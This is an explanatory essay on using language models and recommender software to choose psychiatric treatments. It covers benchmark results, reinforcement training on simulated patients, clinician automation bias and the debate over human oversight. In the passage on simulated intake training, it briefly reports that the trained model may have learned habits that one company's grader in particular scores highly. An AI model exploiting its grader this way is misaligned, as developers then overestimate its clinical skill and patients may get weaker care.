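Expert raters don't solve this, partly because they disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health questions. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The study concludes that they had different views of a good response, which more practice with the rating form would not change. Three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, can't represent the profession, but agreement this low suggests that a model trained on expert ratings depends heavily on which experts its developers hire.

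Professions also differ in what they recommend. *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health* (2025) compares recommendations for the same written case of depression. It reports that 86% of general practitioners, 53% of psychologists and 49% of psychiatrists included a counsellor among their recommendations. A model trained to agree with general practitioners would recommend counsellors far more often than one trained to agree with psychiatrists.

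### Tests on written cases

Researchers mostly test language models by comparing their answers with experts' answers. A 2026 review, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, found 14 studies of models that support clinical decisions, and 13 of them used short written cases.

The psychiatrist Roy Perlis has run several such tests. In *Application of GPT-4 to select next-step antidepressant treatment in major depression* (2023), GPT-4 answered ten cases five times each. Its preferred drugs included at least one of the experts' best choices in 76% of answers, but in 48% it recommended a drug the experts considered poor or dangerous for that patient. In a later test on bipolar depression, with guidelines added to the prompt, the model picked the experts' first choice in 51% of 50 cases, according to Mass General's *Artificial Intelligence Promising As a Decision Support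 Tool When Treating Bipolar Depression*.

*Clinical decision support for pharmacologic management of treatment-resistant depression* (Perlis, Verhaak and colleagues, 2025) tested a model with added guidance on 20 invented cases based on patterns in health records. It reports that the model agreed moderately with an expert panel and avoided contraindicated treatments (those that could harm a particular patient). Community clinicians identified the panel's best treatment in 12 of 91 attempts (13%), and a separate group of expert psychopharmacologists did so in 9 of 140 (6%).

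The second group's result casts doubt on using the panel's choices as the standard. If experts pick the panel's favourite only about one time in 16, agreement with the panel may not show how well a doctor or a model prescribes. The absence of contraindicated drugs is more useful evidence, but 20 cases are too few to show that a model is safe. A model that suggested something dangerous in one case in ten would still have about a one in eight chance of making no dangerous suggestions in 20 cases.

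The largest recent test, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), put 19 cases to 41 models, including recent ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It had no answer key. Each case had three versions: a clinician's note, a relative's account and a message from the patient. One patient resembled the teacher, with four months of low mood, poor concentration and difficulty at work. Some questions were open ("What would you recommend?"), while others asked about one kind of treatment, such as medication. The models gave 35,055 answers. Separately, 29 of them rated treatments from lists, including 139 psychiatric drugs, as a first choice for each case, from −3 (harmful or clearly wrong) to +3 (excellent).

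Models mostly recommended treatments that they also rated well. However, some drugs that appeared in at least 5% of answers about a case had average ratings below zero (27 of 202 such drug-case pairs). Across all kinds of treatment, 18% of the common suggestions had negative ratings when the question named a kind of treatment, compared with 3% when it was open-ended. Asking a question such as "Are there any medications?" seems to produce a longer and weaker list.

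The ratings covered only first choices, so a low rating did not always mean bad advice. For generalised anxiety, each of three benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, appeared in 19% to 30% of answers. Of the 541 answers that mentioned one, 539 included a warning about dependence, a time limit or a statement that the drug should not be the first choice. But the models also produced the ratings, so this method can't reveal a mistake that most of them share.

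Answers also depended on who seemed to be asking. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug that the American regulator has approved for binge-eating disorder. This is how often models recommended it for that case:

| Question | Clinician asks | Relative asks | Patient asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there any medications you would recommend? | 91% | 83% | 79% |
| What would you recommend? | 92% | 36% | 18% |

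The models may have been more cautious with patients, or less sure of the diagnosis. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 cases that involved a disorder, while the patient's version named it in only seven. The diagnosis matters because the models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for bulimia, anorexia and bipolar disorder. Someone with bulimia who describes her binges but is too ashamed to mention vomiting could be recommended the drug as if she had binge eating disorder.

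Tests that state the diagnosis don't measure how well models diagnose patients, which they may do badly. Dolan (2026), in *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*, describes research from the University of California San Francisco in which models overdiagnosed when they had no structured guidance. TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* describes a study in which models recommended different treatments for Black patients than for others.

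### Practising on simulated patients

A model that interviews patients could find out about the vomiting before suggesting a drug. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) trained a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to interview patients by text and then produce a ranked list of diagnoses and a treatment plan. A second language model played the patients during training. Each patient had a detailed history, a changing mood and a tendency to be open, hold back or exaggerate. Patients revealed some facts only if the interviewer asked directly or had first gained their trust.

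A third model graded each interview. Apart from an upper and a lower limit, the reward was:

reward = 3 × clinical score − critical penalty − red-team penalty − system errors

The clinical score runs from 0 to 1, and about half of it depends on diagnosis and management. The rest includes communication and history-taking. Critical penalties include 3 points for a contraindicated treatment and 2 for inventing facts. Red-team penalties include 2 points for missing a warning sign and 1.5 for under-triage, which means treating an emergency as less urgent than it is. System-error penalties include one for long interviews, which starts at 30 turns. Only the largest penalty in each group counts. The model interviewed each patient several times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in the interviews that scored above average.

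These penalties act as outcome weights. An interview with a clinical score of 0.9 and a 1.5-point penalty for under-triage gets a total of 3 × 0.9 − 1.5 = 1.2, the same as a mediocre interview with a clinical score of 0.4 and no penalty. Misjudging an emergency would probably also lower the clinical score, but the developers still had to decide how much good interviewing can make up for a dangerous mistake.

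The reward does not depend on whether patients recover, because the patients are simulated and never take the drug. A language model also wrote the diagnoses and treatments counted as correct for the 48,243 psychiatric training cases, and clinicians did not review them individually.

The researchers then compared the model with its untrained version. In 60 cases, psychiatrists played the patients, and other psychiatrists rated the transcripts without knowing which version had produced them. Automated tests used 127 simulated interviews and another 256 designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

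| Result | Test | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended comprehensive and appropriate treatment | Psychiatrists as patients | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| Recommended an inappropriate treatment | Psychiatrists as patients | 20.0% | 11.7% |
| Left out at least one critical question | Simulated interviews | 96.9% | 60.6% |
| Recommended a contraindicated treatment | Provocative interviews | 6.2% | 0.8% |
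| Under-triaged an emergency | Provocative interviews | 30.5% | 12.9% |

Psychiatrists gave the trained version of the model the higher overall score in 46 of the 60 cases, which is good evidence that practice on simulated patients improved its interviewing. Its treatment plans remained weak, with fewer than half comprehensive and appropriate. The number of interviews with inappropriate treatments fell from 12 to 7, but this could be due to chance. The study did not compare the model with human clinicians or with larger models.

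The automated grader preferred the trained version in 55 of the same 60 cases, more often than the psychiatrists did. When simulated patients replaced the psychiatrists as well, the improvement looked about three times as large in standardised terms. A case's improvement in simulation was almost unrelated to the improvement the psychiatrists saw in it (a correlation of 0.09). The gain was also smaller with an OpenAI grader than with the Google grader (0.165 against 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the model may have learned some habits that Google's grader in particular scores highly.

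Even psychiatrists are imperfect stand-ins for patients, because they may describe symptoms in textbook order. When psychiatrists played the patients, the trained model's interviews took a median of 60 turns, compared with 8 for the untrained version. A psychiatrist playing a role can finish an interview that long, but the teacher, who has trouble concentrating, might give up halfway. Text also hides slowed movement and signs of intoxication, and a single interview can't show whether she would take the drug or tolerate it.

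### Balancing empathy and safety

Therapy chatbots are meant to meet several goals at once, and training them on one can make them worse at another. Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental disorder. Empathy was the top priority for 62.7% of them. The researchers turned 150 of the survey responses into patient profiles and had GPT-5 play those patients and rank possible replies to posts from mental health forums. They then trained versions of a small model, Mistral 7B, on the rankings.

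One version learned only from the empathy rankings. Another used a method that in effect maximises a weighted sum:

total = 0.5 × empathy + 0.5 × safety

| Version | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Trained on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The percentages are win rates, which show how often each version's reply beat those of six other models on 600 questions. A 62.6% safety score therefore does not mean that 62.6% of a version's replies were safe. The table suggests a trade-off, as the balanced version lost 16 points of empathy and gained about 15 of safety. Adding more goals weakened the effect. In a second round of tests against other models, a version trained on safety and five other qualities, including trust and respect for autonomy, won 52.3% of its safety comparisons, while the untrained model won 46.8%. The difference was not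 statistically significant.

Beikzadeh and colleagues say that safety should be a hard constraint, but a weighted sum doesn't make it one, because an extremely warm reply can still score higher than a safer one. A hard constraint would remove unsafe replies before the rest are compared, much as a clinician can exclude a dangerous drug before PETRUSHKA ranks the others.

GPT-5, playing patients, provided both the training signal and the judgements used to calculate the win rates. Six clinicians checked 100 questions and preferred the six-quality version to the untrained model, but they did not compare the two versions in the table. The evidence for a trade-off between empathy and safety therefore comes only from GPT-5's judgements.

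The clinicians' agreement with GPT-5 also provides limited reassurance. GPT-5's overall preference matched the clinicians' majority in 70.3% of cases where they had a favourite, but it chose the trained version every time, so always choosing that version would have done equally well. The clinicians barely agreed with one another, with agreement scores of 0.048 for overall preference and 0.184 for safety, where 0 is chance. Nobody measured whether patients felt or functioned better after talking to any of the versions.

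### When a typical answer misleads

Garcia and colleagues argue that even a well-trained chatbot would still pose some risk. A language model tends to give an answer that suits what most people would mean by a question and how most would understand the reply. Psychiatric patients are more likely than others to mean or understand something different. "You may feel worse before you feel better" reassures most people who are starting an antidepressant, but a man who believes that his doctors are poisoning him might take it as an admission that they are.

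Their example is a patient with paranoid schizophrenia who writes that a drug cartel is after him and asks what to do. Going into hiding or calling the police would be sensible advice for most people, but it could reinforce this patient's delusion.

One reply is that a model could recognise the delusion, and there is some evidence for this. idw's *Study Provides Initial Evidence of AI's Potential in Psychopathological Assessment* (2026) reports that the two best models identified individual signs of mental illness in interview transcripts with 72% accuracy, compared with 68% for clinicians who also had video and sound. The study used only three interviews and can't support a comparison with experienced psychiatrists, but it weakens the claim that text leaves out too much for a model to notice that something is wrong.

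Garcia and colleagues answer that recognising a delusion doesn't settle how to respond. A psychiatrist might acknowledge the patient's fear, gently test the belief or change the subject. The best choice depends on how distressed the patient is and how much he trusts her. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks accuracy is enough, but psychiatrists have learned this skill, and the argument doesn't prove that a model can't learn it too.

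Developers could also train models on unusual patients. Garcia and colleagues accept that this would help with well-studied conditions, but expect it to fail for people whose circumstances are unusual even among patients. They imagine someone with anxiety and paranoid thoughts who is running out of medication during a snowstorm while her partner is stranded at work. A chatbot might suggest calling her partner, which is generally reasonable advice but could make her panic worse. It could ask what has happened, but a person in crisis may be unable to explain.

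Schmidgall and colleagues found that practice with guarded and difficult patients cut a model's under-triage by more than half, so under-triage is at least partly a training problem. The trained model still missed about one emergency in eight, often when a patient had hidden a crisis behind physical complaints.

The argument also relies on a narrow idea of what is typical. A model predicts each word from the whole conversation so far, so a typical reply to someone who has described hearing voices can differ from a typical reply to someone who hasn't. This helps only if the patient has revealed enough, which depends on the interview.

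Garcia and colleagues show convincingly that no amount of data will remove every such mistake. But clinicians misread patients too, and the woman in the snowstorm had no therapist to call, as Garcia and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot should answer her depends on how often it makes things worse compared with the help she could otherwise get, which their argument can't determine. They would approve chatbots for one use and one group of patients at a time, starting with closely supervised support for mild depression or anxiety, and withdraw approval if problems appeared.

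### Tools that ask before they advise

Some psychiatrists would rather use language models to collect information than to choose treatments. At Johns Hopkins, psychiatrist Jacob Taylor and his colleagues are developing PhippsBot, which gathers a patient's history by text chat and writes a report for the psychiatrist to read before the first interview. "It's not giving advice. It's not making decisions," Taylor says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (2026). First interviews can take several hours, and the team hopes PhippsBot will shorten the wait for an appointment.

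Satodiya also favours using language models for supporting tasks, such as arranging a long medication history into a timeline or drafting an explanation of side effects, as long as a clinician checks the important facts and makes the final decision about medication.

Correll (2026), in *AI and the Future of Psychiatry*, would let software suggest treatments but not guess at missing facts about a patient. If it lacks information on whether the patient has liver disease or has ever been manic or suicidal, it must produce questions instead of a recommendation. Correll, who is helping to develop such a product, says that in data on 40,000 patients from the Mayo Clinic, clinicians whose past choices matched the system's suggestions had better results. This is weak evidence that following the system helps, because those clinicians may have differed in other ways.

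Collecting a history is safer than prescribing, but a poor history can still lead to a poor prescription. If the report omits a past manic episode because the software's interview didn't cover mania, a busy psychiatrist may not ask about it either. Instructing the model may not prevent this, since the trained Google model still left out a critical question in most simulated interviews despite the penalty for doing so. A filter that scans replies for dangerous advice can't catch a missing question. Schmidgall and colleagues suggest a separate checklist that keeps the interview open until the software has covered every required topic.

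Such a checklist could also include what the patient most wants to change and which side effects she most wants to avoid. The teacher's psychiatrist would then know about her job and her fear of gaining weight before they discussed any drugs.

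## What clinicians contribute, and when their oversight fails

Even a good checklist records only what someone thought to ask and what the patient chose to say. A psychiatrist who meets the teacher can hear how slowly she speaks, notice that her clothes have become loose, and see that she tears up when she mentions her head teacher but not when she mentions her classes. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, the psychiatrist Daniel Barron explains that clinicians must collect this evidence themselves, as well as interpret it, from signs such as tone of voice and shifts in body language.

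A question about the past can overturn a recommendation. Suppose he asks whether she has ever needed very little sleep without feeling tired. She remembers three weeks at university when she slept three hours a night, talked non-stop and spent her rent on a motorbike. She has never thought of this as an illness, so her medical records don't mention it. It may have been mania, which would point to bipolar disorder. An antidepressant taken alone can trigger mania in people with bipolar disorder. Aifred's developers left people with the disorder out of their training data, but unless someone enters the episode, the software will still calculate the teacher's chance of remission on each antidepressant.

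The right treatment also depends on the reason for a score. A patient's 3 for trouble sleeping could come from depression, building work next door or afternoon coffee, and a sedating antidepressant makes sense only if the cause is depression. If her score hasn't fallen after six weeks on a drug, a model may recommend switching, but her psychiatrist may learn that she stopped taking it after ten days because it made her feel sick and was too embarrassed to tell the clinic. He can also find out how much nausea she would put up with to be teaching again by the autumn.

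Software could collect some of this information. A questionnaire can cover past mania for every patient, while a tired doctor with ten minutes may forget to ask about it. Clinicians can notice an odd answer and follow it up, but they lose this advantage if they spend the appointment confirming what is on the screen.

### How advice changes prescribing

*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested how seeing a recommendation before prescribing affects clinicians' choices. In August 2019, 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for written cases. Each saw 17 scenarios: five without advice, eight with a correct recommendation and four with an incorrect one. The researchers made up the recommendations and presented them as the output of machine-learning models. Five experienced psychopharmacologists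 had scored 24 antidepressants for each case as a best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or a poor one (0). The researchers measured accuracy as the average score of the drugs that clinicians picked.

| What clinicians saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No recommendation | 0.357 |
| A correct recommendation | 0.384 |
| An incorrect recommendation | 0.299 |

Correct advice made no clear difference to clinicians' accuracy (38.4%, compared with 35.7% without advice), but incorrect advice lowered it to 29.9%. One incorrect recommendation was venlafaxine, which can raise blood pressure, for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. At these rates, advice must be correct about 68% of the time for clinicians to do as well with it as without it (0.68 × 38.4% + 0.32 × 29.9% = 35.7%). In the experiment, the advice was correct two-thirds of the time, and clinicians' average accuracy with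 it was 35.6%. They would have scored 66.7% by always following the top recommendation.

Explanations didn't help clinicians reject bad advice. When an incorrect recommendation came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, clinicians' accuracy fell to 0.262, the lowest in the experiment. Their confidence stayed between 3.6 and 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was right, wrong or absent.

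Accuracy means agreement with five experts from the north-eastern United States, and experts often disagree about the best drug, so an accuracy of 0.357 doesn't prove that clinicians prescribe badly. The evidence that incorrect advice did harm is more convincing, because the experts had judged those drugs to be poor choices. The sample is a weakness. Jacobs and colleagues recruited through social media over two days and paid each participant with a $20 gift card. A surprisingly large share of participants, one fifth, called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning. This group took the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% among people with no familiarity, and greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy. Some of them may have been answering without paying attention.

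Clinicians may also discount good advice because of its source. *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* (Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 83 Canadian psychiatrists, more than half of them still in training. They read notes from four visits by an invented patient, each with a treatment recommendation. Everyone saw the same recommendations, but half believed an AI had produced them and half believed the patient's own psychiatrist had. On a scale from 1 to 5, correct recommendations scored 3.13 when labelled as the AI's and 3.61 when labelled as the psychiatrist's. Incorrect ones, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working, scored 1.75 with the AI label and 1.86 with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance.

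Maslej and colleagues suggest that psychiatrists relied on the label when the advice looked fine and read more closely when it looked wrong. That is plausible, but the label's effect on ratings was not reliably larger for correct advice than for incorrect advice. A psychiatrist who has met the patient also deserves some extra trust. Participants only rated the advice, so we don't know whether the label would have changed a prescription.

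Neither experiment involved today's language models, but a 2025 study, *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, did. Licensed mental health clinicians rated answers by GPT-4 and by experts to letters in a Swedish newspaper's advice column. They couldn't tell the two apart, but they gave higher ratings to answers they believed an expert had written. Since they were guessing at the author, they may instead have assumed that the answers they liked were by experts.

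### Over-reliance in newer experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. The teacher's psychiatrist would make an error of commission if he prescribed the top-ranked antidepressant even after hearing about her three weeks without sleep, and an error of omission if he never asked about her sleep because the screen showed no warning.

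*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) describes an experiment in which physicians each treated 60 invented patients for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but these labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and learned immediately whether the patient recovered, so they had ample opportunity to discover that the AI was wrong.

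| | Effective drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients who got the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients who got the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness in "highly sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness in "less sensitive" patients, out of 100 | 51 | 47 |
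| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

Physicians withheld the effective drug from 44% of the patients with the unfavourable label. When the drug was useless, they saw most patients recover and credited the drug.

AI may not be the main cause. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in members of the public who weren't told that the labels came from an AI. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease except the label, so relying on it was partly reasonable. A psychiatrist choosing between sertraline and mirtazapine has far more information. But psychiatrists share one of the physicians' difficulties. Many depressed patients improve on placebo, so a psychiatrist who follows a recommender and sees patients recover learns little about whether its ranking was right.

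Training may not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians whose version of ChatGPT contained planted errors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

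Studies can overestimate how often AI causes clinicians' mistakes, because people and software find some of the same cases hard. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who saw an incorrect suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion made the same error in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference could be due to chance. Without that comparison, all 29 errors would have been counted as over-reliance. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but this gap may also partly reflect how hard the cases were.

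Who uses the software also matters. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they reported trusting them less. The same article describes an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that experts and more self-confident people were harder to mislead. Perhaps psychiatrists are also harder to mislead, which would fit PETRUSHKA's smaller effect among them.

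Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring, though scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped patients prepare for specialist appointments. Researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which patients had used it, so the doctors were apparently not copying its conclusions wholesale. However, comparing whole sets of notes could miss a few bad decisions, and this chatbot did not choose drugs.

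*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. Software that marks a spot on a mammogram has improved cancer detection, and a radiologist can check the mark by looking at the spot. Checking a diagnosis takes about as much reasoning as making one. This may explain why, in one trial, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on difficult written cases, while doctors scored 76% with its help and 74% without it. Sánchez presents the idea as untested. If it is right, antidepressant recommendations are among the hardest outputs to check, because the clinician has no image to inspect and the result takes weeks to appear.

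### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software may get worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study with direct evidence of this, and it concerns colonoscopy. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, nineteen experienced endoscopists in Poland found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the examinations they did without it. In the three months after, that rate fell to 22.4% in the examinations they still did without AI.

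The study wasn't randomised, and the patients may have changed between the two periods. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says there are several reasons to be cautious about blaming AI alone. In *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, Okumura and colleagues interpret its results as a sign that endoscopists keep learning while they use AI.

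Neither study provides much evidence about psychiatrists, whose equivalent skills include sensing that a patient is holding something back. But a decline in these skills would be harder to spot than in endoscopy, where units count adenomas, because few clinics could count the bipolar histories their doctors failed to uncover. Sánchez proposes regular tests of how well clinicians work without AI. Each year, a clinic could have actors play patients who mention a manic episode only if asked.

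### What clinicians and patients want from these tools

*AI for mental health* (Fischer, Mann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 psychiatrists, psychologists and psychotherapists, mainly in Germany. Only 18% rated specific therapy recommendations as very important for an AI tool to show, compared with 73% for predictions about suicidality and 64% for symptom severity. Yet 62% agreed that precise, personalised therapy was a likely benefit of AI, and 58% said the same of easier therapy selection.

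Fischer and colleagues conclude that clinicians want help with decisions but not instructions. This is a reasonable reading, but the two questions used different scales, so someone who rated recommendations as fairly important could well be in the 62% without being in the 18%. The researchers recruited respondents through their own professional contacts, and 44% had no formal knowledge of AI. Respondents wanted about 80% accuracy before they would trust a prediction, while Aifred's model correctly predicted whether patients would remit in 60% of cases.

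Evidence on patients' views of oversight comes from an even smaller group. Mokhtar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 24 American adults who reported having obsessive-compulsive disorder. Several said that a good psychiatrist pays attention to how patients speak and what is going on in their lives. One participant had experienced a rare side effect from every drug she had tried. She wanted her doses adjusted by a person who knew this, rather than a computer using a formula.

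Most participants accepted AI as an aid under a clinician's supervision. One didn't mind a therapist consulting AI about the evidence for a treatment, but would dislike getting the answer directly from the AI. Another didn't want an AI therapist, but would welcome phone software that learned her habits and detected when she was becoming manic. A third thought AI could write practice scripts for exposure therapy.

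These interviews took place in 2024, when chatbots were much weaker, so the participants' worries about invented facts may be partly out of date. Their preference for human reassurance also needs careful interpretation, because repeatedly seeking reassurance is a feature of obsessive-compulsive disorder, and Mokhtar and colleagues note that too much of it can keep the symptoms going. A clinician who sometimes declines to reassure may therefore be more useful than a chatbot that always gives reassurance.

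### When review can catch errors

A clinician who reviews AI recommendations can add errors as well as remove them. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them unsuitable. A clinician catches 6 of those 10 but replaces 5% of the 90 suitable ones with something unsuitable. That leaves 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 errors, only slightly fewer than 10. If the software improves until only 4 recommendations are unsuitable, a clinician with the same rates leaves 1.6 errors and adds 4.8. The total is then 6.4, which is worse than using the software without review. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that doctors examining the esophagus rejected correct AI suggestions and reached the wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases.

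Some errors are more serious than others, however. A psychiatrist who discovers the teacher's possible mania prevents far more harm than he causes by swapping a few good antidepressants for slightly worse ones. Review should catch the dangerous mistakes, and whether it does depends on how clinics organise it.

Oversight takes time. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports particular concern about over-reliance when clinicians are rushed or overloaded. A doctor with an hour to approve 40 recommendations has 90 seconds for each, which may be enough to spot a dangerous combination of drugs but not to ask about a patient's years at university.

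The reviewer also needs information that didn't pass through the software. If he reads only the PHQ-9 answers that the model used and a summary that the same system wrote, he can't find out what both left out. Forming an opinion before he sees the recommendation may help him use what he knows. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which trainee teachers did better against misleading advice if they had made their own judgement before seeing it. Psychiatrists may respond differently, and a doctor who has already made a poor choice might stick to it. Still, the step takes little time, and the teacher's psychiatrist could write down the drug he would choose, and why, before he opens the ranking.

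The software should show its uncertainty, so that the psychiatrist can see when two drugs are too close to separate and choose between them based on the teacher's fear of weight gain. In the autism experiment, clinicians tended to be more confident when they had AI support, but their confidence wasn't related to whether the software was right, and its developers now plan to display how certain it is. Such figures cover only the uncertainty that the model can estimate, so a model without the teacher's history of possible mania could give a narrow range and still be dangerously wrong.

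Clinicians must also be free to refuse recommendations. If accepting one takes a click and rejecting it takes a page of justification, busy doctors will accept more of them. Sánchez points out that a doctor may be blamed for following bad advice or for rejecting good advice. He suggests studying how often clinicians override software, but warns that a rate near zero could mean either blind acceptance or an excellent tool. The rate would be easier to interpret if doctors briefly noted why they rejected a recommendation, such as "possible past mania", and particularly if they also noted why they accepted one.

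Finally, reviewers need to learn how their decisions turned out. Prescribers usually get only selective and anecdotal feedback, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Management of Major Depression*, and many patients never return to have their antidepressant adjusted. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments got complete feedback within seconds and still misjudged the labels. Someone therefore has to tally results across patients. In those experiments, a four-line table of recoveries by label and treatment would have shown the mistake.

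### Should a clinician always have to be involved?

In the American Academy's publication, the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman said that a human must always be involved, because AI had not been able to evaluate its own workings without bias and nobody had yet shown from real outcomes that it was safe and effective in mental health care. Another contributor, Nicholas Jacobson, whose team tested the therapy chatbot Therabot, agrees for now. People monitored the conversations in his trial, and he considers no generative AI ready to treat diagnosed conditions by itself. When choosing drugs, the case for involving a clinician rests mostly on information the software lacks, so a recommender can be well calibrated on average and still be unsafe for a particular patient.

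Opponents of a strict requirement point to the shortage of clinicians. Fischer and colleagues cite estimates that 77% of American counties lack adequate psychiatric care, and say that Germans often wait over three months for a first consultation with a psychotherapist. If the requirement made the teacher wait that long for someone to approve a drug that guidelines already recommend as a first choice, she could lose a term's work.

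Supporters of clinician oversight can answer that the clinician needn't be a specialist. General practitioners already prescribe antidepressants, and someone has to be available if a patient reacts badly in the second week. This is a good answer where patients can easily see a general practitioner. It is weaker in low-income countries, where mental health resources can be 100 times scarcer than in high-income ones and the alternative to software may be no treatment at all. But patients in those countries are also the least likely to get help if they become manic on a recommended drug.

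Human prescribing is also inconsistent, and the clinicians in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment often disagreed with the experts even without any advice. The law professor Hank Greely argues that AI should not have to be perfect, and that we should ask whether care is better with or without a human in the loop. The psychologist Robert Levenson adds that clinicians get tired and distracted, and that people should compare how often terrible events happen under human and automated care instead of reacting to each one. These tests are fair, but supporters of mandatory review can reply that disagreement among clinicians also leaves regulators without an agreed standard for judging the software.

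The hardest objection to answer is that review can become a formality. As Sánchez notes, a clinician can satisfy a rule about human oversight by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The patient then believes that a doctor has considered her case, and the doctor takes responsibility for a decision he didn't really make. Supporters of review would respond by giving the clinician more time and independent information, but this uses up the time that the software was supposed to save. If a proper review takes a psychiatrist 30 minutes, as long as choosing a drug unaided, the software is worth having only if it improves the choice.

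Barron proposes deciding task by task, comparing how well software and people do each one. He would let software handle low-risk tasks, such as booking appointments or giving standard advice on sleep, and keep substantial human oversight of definitive diagnoses. By the same reasoning, renewing a drug that has suited someone for a year needs less review than starting one, and Utah's scheme for renewals reduces checks in stages. Levenson also asks whether some clinical decisions should always involve an AI. A program that prompted the teacher's psychiatrist to confirm he had checked for past mania could prevent a serious mistake without choosing a treatment.

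Greely puts the burden of proof on those who promote AI. If they can show that it works at least as well without a human for some patients, he would not require one to be directly involved in its use. The trials of PETRUSHKA and Aifred's system can't provide that proof, because clinicians made the final decision in every group. Researchers would have to let software choose treatments for some patients and compare them with patients whose clinicians could reject its advice. They could begin with people for whom several first-line antidepressants are suitable, since a poor choice among those drugs does the least harm. Someone would first have to interview these patients about past mania and other risks.

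## Patients' own goals, consent and compulsory treatment

A clinician's power to overrule software doesn't help a patient whose goals differ from the measure of success that the clinician and the software share. Suppose a teacher with depression wants to get back to her classroom. If the software ranks drugs by depression scores and her psychiatrist judges success the same way, her treatment won't be chosen for how well it helps her return to teaching.

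### Whose values the ranking follows

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall described this problem in *Computer knows best?* (2019), using the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by how long patients survived free of disease. One patient with terminal cancer may want every possible month, while another may prefer a shorter life with less treatment. Both would get a ranking based on survival, and nothing would prompt them or their doctors to notice that choosing this measure was a value judgement. McDougall accepts that a doctor can discuss the patient's wishes once the list appears. But she argues that the ranking itself should reflect each patient's goals, and she calls software that can do this "value-flexible".

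The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, quoted by DataEthics.eu, replies that giving advice and making a decision are separate tasks, and that respect for autonomy requires involving patients only in the decision. He is right about predictions, since the teacher's wishes shouldn't change the estimate of how much weight she will gain on a drug. But a ranking combines predictions with judgments about how much each outcome matters, so it contains part of the decision. PETRUSHKA shows only three drugs, and a patient is unlikely to choose the one ranked fourth, even if it ranked there because of priorities she doesn't share.

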